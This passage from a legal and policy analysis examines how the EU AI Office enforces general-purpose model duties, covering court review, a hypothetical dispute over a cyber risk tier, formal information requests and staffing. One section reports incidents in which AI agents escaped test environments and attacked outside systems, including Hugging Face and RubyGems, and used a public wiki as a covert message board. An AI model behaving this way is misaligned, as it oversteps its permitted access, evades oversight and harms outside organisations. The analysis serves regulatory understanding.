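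The AI Office could strengthen its position by issuing guidance. In the chapter's recitals, Signatories recognise that the chapter is to be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". If the AI Office published guidance that a cyber tier should normally lie below a 50% success rate on a given kind of test, a Signatory with a tier at 70% would have to explain the difference. The guidance would not bind the courts, and non-signatories have not agreed to follow it in interpreting the chapter. But it would give companies notice of what the AI Office expects, which could help the Commission show negligence later.

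### Who has to prove what

In EU law, an authority that wants to punish a company has to prove the infringement, but Article 55 and the Code place positive duties on the provider. If the provider cannot produce a risk assessment, or produces one that does not support its conclusion, the Commission can use that as proof that it has not met those duties. A provider that has not signed the Code has to show that it has used adequate alternative means, without waiting for the Commission to find a fault.

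A provider can challenge a decision before the General Court, normally within two months and ten days of receiving it, and can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the provider persuades the court's president to suspend it. To do so, the provider must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue alone rarely qualifies.

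EU judges usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. In a case about an AI model, judges could therefore ask why the Commission had counted cheating as success or ignored a contrary test result, even if they would not choose a scoring rule themselves.

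The Commission must also use people who understand the subject. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had refused, on the advice of a group of experts, to let a university import an electron microscope duty-free. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid, partly because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge. An AI company could make the same argument against an evaluation by people with no experience of hacking or biological weapons.

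*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) is more helpful to the Commission. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines, although its scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The court upheld the ban, accepting that public institutions may decide what level of risk is unacceptable and may act before science has fully established the danger, as long as they do not rely on pure conjecture. The Commission could cite this case to argue that it makes the final decision on acceptable risk when it restricts a model.

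The argument would be less persuasive for a fine. A company must be able to foresee what conduct is punishable, and a provider could object that no rule indicated that 70% was too high. For fines, the courts also have "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can make their own assessment and cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The Commission is therefore in a stronger position when it requires a future safeguard than when it fines a provider for a tier it considers too lenient.

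### A hypothetical dispute

The company with the 70% tier releases its model across the EU. Its Model Report gives a 60% success rate on the hacking test, which is below the tier, so the company has not restricted the hacking functions. The AI Office thinks a 60% success rate is already dangerous, because a criminal gang can try several hospitals until one attack succeeds.

The AI Office asks for more samples and for the company's records of how it chose the tier. The records show that the company's staff first proposed a 50% threshold and raised it to 70% after an early version of the model scored 55%. The AI Office now has grounds to doubt the justification, and the Commission could later cite the records as evidence of negligence or intent. The change does not prove a breach, because the staff may have had a good technical reason for it.

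After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office has experts test the model with better software. They get a success rate of 62%, which is still below the tier. At 75%, the company's own Framework would have required the extra safeguards, and the argument about the tier would hardly have mattered. With the lower result, the Commission has to rely on other evidence, such as incidents in which criminals used weaker models to break into hospitals. It concludes that it has a serious and substantiated concern, and asks the company to limit the hacking functions to vetted users.

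At this stage, both sides have good reasons to settle. The company could offer to vet users without admitting that its tier was wrong, and the Commission could make that commitment binding without having to defend a figure in court. This would better protect the hospitals, but the 70% tier might remain in place and apply to the company's next model.

In this example the company refuses, so the Commission opens proceedings. It sends preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in at most 50 pages, excluding evidence. The company can see the documents the Commission relies on, and a small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly the whole file. The Commission then fines the company for not carrying out the measure. It does not have to prove separately that the tier breached Article 55, although the company can argue in court that the measure was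 unlawful.

The table gives an invented but plausible timetable, with the deadlines that the rules set.

| Step | Weeks after release | Deadline in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office receives the Framework | One week before | Five business days after the company approves it |
| Interim Model Report | 0 | Without delay |
| Full Model Report | 3 | 15 business days after release |
| Request for information | 5 | None |
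| Company's answer | 9 | Set by the Commission, which may extend it |
| Request for access to the model | 14 | None; the request sets the date for access |
| End of the evaluation | 22 | None |
| Request for mitigation | 26 | None; normally at least ten working days for the company to respond first |
| Preliminary findings | 34 | None |
| Company's written observations | 37 | Set by the Commission, at least 21 days |
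| Decision on a fine | 50 | None, apart from the limitation period |

Nearly all the fixed deadlines apply to the company or protect its right to respond, and the rules hardly limit how long the Commission may take. In this example, the model is on the market without the extra safeguards for almost a year, and the company may have released two or three successors by then. The Commission could act much sooner with an interim measure, but it would need to show urgency and an apparent infringement before its experts had finished testing.

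### Common rules as a fallback

The Act has another remedy if the problem lies with the Code rather than with one company. Under Article 56, the Commission may set "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code is ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A committee of member states would vote on the proposed rules and could block them. Unlike the Code, the rules would bind every provider, including Meta and others that have not signed.

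The 2025 finding that the Code was adequate closed this route, at least for now. It is unclear whether the Commission could return to it. The date in the provision may apply only to the absence of a finished code, in which case a later finding of inadequacy could still trigger common rules. If the date applies to both conditions, the opportunity has passed. The first reading seems better, because the fallback is meant to ensure that providers always have workable rules. But a provider that disliked the new rules could use the second reading to argue against them.

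A less disruptive option is to revise the Code. Under Article 56(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review of codes, particularly as new standards emerge. The Office could use a review to propose common cyber tiers or a minimum safety margin, but companies that objected to the new limits could decline to sign the revised Code. Common rules would remove that choice. They could in principle include thresholds, since they may cover how providers assess and manage systemic risks.

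## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. The Commission has not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings, required safeguards or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Most of the public record comes from speeches and press briefings, because neither the questions nor the answers appear to be public.

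### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited by MLex.

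The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, apparently without saying when it sent them, so its statement is consistent with either date. 24 August seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm has seen first-hand how the AI Office supervises providers.

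The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider could still be fined for ignoring one, because the Act makes replies to simple requests optional only in its rules for AI systems.

It is less clear who received which questions. Mondaq describes two sets, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. It says the second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Under either account, the figure of 30 does not show how many companies had to answer questions about systemic risk. Probably far fewer did.

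The Commission at first named no recipients. On 9 October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) summarises, but could not verify, a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office considered these insufficient.

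The deadlines are not public either. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists every company had replied by 9 November, 10 to 11 weeks after the first requests, and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

### Which judgements the questions test

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed three subjects: security, external evaluation, and monitoring how people use the models. Constantin reports that on 9 October she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mondaq adds that the security questions covered physical, human and AI-related threats.

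The Code gives providers some discretion in deciding which outside evaluator is suitable, whether a new model is similar enough to an older one to need no outside test, and how closely to monitor a model after release. The AI Office can check many of these decisions against facts, such as who tested the model, for how many days and with what access, without having to judge how much risk is acceptable.

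None of the public accounts mentions risk tiers, safety margins or acceptance criteria. This is weak evidence that the AI Office is not examining them, since the questions are not public and the additional questions on Article 55 may cover these topics. The AI Office also has less need to ask Signatories about their tiers, because it already holds their full Frameworks. A formal request may be its first chance to see how a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, decides what risk to accept.

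Virkkunen told journalists at a press briefing in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges providers to test very capable models with external experts. The Code requires this in most cases, but the Act's recital also mentions internal testing. If the Commission adopted her reading in a formal decision, a provider that has not signed the Code could no longer rely on its own tests alone. Her remark does not have that effect, and a provider could ask a court to follow the recital instead.

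### The agents that escaped their tests

In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation during tests. More cases involving OpenAI followed in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the sequence:

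- 5 September: OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board
- 7 September: the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this
- 11 September: researchers published details of an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when OpenAI filed its report. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it.

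At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks, and in extreme cases could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But the powers Regnier described were already in Article 93. He did not name a model that the Commission might recall, and no public step towards a recall has followed.

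On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved, and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had filed reports, but said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said other companies had also had incidents, and companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

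That last point is a problem for the Code as a whole. A provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed or use it to correct its risk estimate. A determination that a risk is acceptable is weaker if it assumes the provider would detect an escape but outsiders detected the last one.

The press accounts do not make clear whether the November questions were another formal request under Article 91. If they were, an incomplete answer could lead to a fine. It could also help the Commission meet one of the conditions for running its own tests on a model, which is that information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Documents a company volunteers do not count towards that condition.

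### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the coverage dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An attack on a real company has real effects, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

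A provider could therefore have a good defence against a fine for the escape itself if the model was not yet on sale. The defence is much weaker once the provider releases that model or a close successor. By then it knows that the model can break out of a test environment and attack other systems, and Article 55 requires it to assess the risk of the model it is selling. The exclusion for testing does not entitle it to ignore this knowledge. A Signatory has also promised, under Measure 4.2, to continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

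These incidents could trigger two duties under the Code. A company must reassess its Framework early if a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable, and it must update a Model Report if its justification no longer holds. Neither the Commission nor the two companies appear to have announced that a company reopened an acceptance determination or updated a Model Report because of the incidents. A company could have done either privately, since the full documents are confidential.

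The November questions come closest to this issue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's account of them, according to which they cover how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A company that changed nothing would have to explain why an agent attacking outsiders was consistent with its earlier conclusion. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which would affect any provider that relies on monitoring to keep a risk acceptable.

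Virkkunen has publicly suggested a stricter test. In the remarks that cash.ch reported, she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she allowed that such warnings might be marketing. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, after placing it in its own Critical category for cyber capability. Measure 4.2 allows OpenAI to do this if the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. Virkkunen's comment leaves out the safeguards, so it is closer to ALLAI's view than to the Code's text.

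### Advice, interpretation and complaints

Besides its formal powers, the AI Office has several ways to influence how providers use their discretion, none of which can bind a provider directly.

| Channel | What it does | How it can affect a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Discusses how to apply the Code | Puts Signatories on notice of the AI Office's views |
| Published analyses and workshop reports | Suggest how to read particular measures | Give the AI Office a benchmark for its questions |
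| Scientific panel | Advises, and can send an alert about a risk | Can prompt an evaluation, which the provider must allow |
| Complaints from companies that build on a model | Allege a breach of the Act | Can supply the facts for a formal request |
| Whistleblower tool | Collects reports from insiders | Can reveal records the AI Office should ask for |

The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 and chairs it. The Code had 29 signatories at the time, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), compared with the 21 that the Commission listed in September. The European Commission says a document called the Vademecum contains the members' names and the rules of procedure. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year and publishes high-level summaries of its meetings (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). It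 had met four times by mid-July.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can support monitoring and help assess systemic risk, according to CADE. It also said that marginal-risk clauses are for exceptional circumstances. About six weeks later, it sent providers formal questions about monitoring after release. A Signatory that followed the Taskforce would have known to expect questions on this topic, which is a practical benefit of signing. The public learns less, because a high-level summary does not show which company argued for a looser reading or whether the AI Office accepted it.

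The AI Office's views on qualified evaluators and the Commission's analysis of Commitment 8, both from October, are more detailed than the Taskforce's summaries. Signatories have accepted that the Safety and Security Chapter is to be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance, but a provider could dispute whether a workshop report or a legal analysis counts as guidance, and only the EU courts can settle what the Act means.

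The scientific panel has a stronger legal position because it can send a qualified alert. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than three may come from any one country. Most work in academia. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which providers can check for conflicts.

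The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired working groups that drafted the Safety and Security Chapter, so they know better than most what the drafters meant by an "appropriate" tier. A provider might reply that the drafters' intentions are not law, and that people who wrote a standard may tend to read it strictly.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, people's ability to monitor advanced models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Four weeks later, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents and monitoring. The overlap suggests that the panel's advice may already be shaping the Office's questions, although both bodies could have been reacting to the same news. The panel does not appear to have announced a qualified alert.

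The complaint and whistleblower tools opened when enforcement began, according to Verdict. Mondaq notes that a complaint from a company that builds on a model can give the AI Office a factual basis for an inquiry, but does not establish liability or impose a penalty. A whistleblower's report could be more useful for testing a provider's judgement, since insiders may know how the company set its risk tiers. The number of complaints and reports does not appear to be public.

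### Staff and testing capacity

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Virkkunen's written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. When the chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter finished their work in July 2025, they endorsed targets of 100 people for the safety unit and 200 overall. Just before enforcement began, the AI Office had therefore reached about 70% of the overall target, but only about 40% of the target for the safety unit, which would challenge a provider's risk assessment.

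By a rough calculation, the unit's 40 people can read every Model Report and test a few models in depth, but they could not test every flagship model without outside help. Suppose ten providers each release two flagship models a year. If four specialists spend three weeks on each of the 20 Model Reports, the work takes 240 person-weeks a year, or between five and six full-time staff. If an evaluation occupies ten people for three months, four evaluations a year need ten full-time staff, and evaluating all 20 models would need 50.

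The AI Office's call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety includes a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement on 30 July, it also named Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. It is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to a heise report summarised in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Secure environments are especially important for testing a model that has already escaped from its developer's test environment.

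The EU's access to the models has also improved. In May, the Commission still relied on companies to volunteer it. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and public accounts don't indicate that its work is an evaluation under Article 92. Its tests may still show the Commission whether the companies' cyber safeguards work as well as the companies claim.

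### No public evaluation, proceeding or fine

Headlines in October said the Commission was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 November, Virkkunen said more cautiously that the first actions are always requests for information, and that opening investigations is also possible. The Commission sent further requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December, but these concerned "nudification" apps and used the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

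The AI Office may have started an evaluation without announcing it, because the Act does not require an announcement. It must consult the AI Board before starting one, and Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions a review of technological developments but no consultation about testing a model. This is only weak evidence that no evaluation has begun, because a public summary could omit a confidential item and the consultation could take place between meetings.

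Four months is also a short time for a case of this kind. The strictest duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to the first large platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law in December 2023, against the social network X, and did not impose its first fine until December 2025. At that pace, formal proceedings against an AI provider could have begun by December 2026, but a fine that year would have been remarkably fast.

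The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to move faster. Together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, they sent an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

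The Commission has not publicly rejected any provider's risk tier, safety margin or acceptance determination. It may do so later, since the AI Office was still analysing the first answers in November, but so far other companies have no published ruling to follow. A provider setting a cyber tier in December 2026 knows that the AI Office will ask who tested its model and how it monitors use, but not whether the AI Office would accept a threshold of 50% or 70%.
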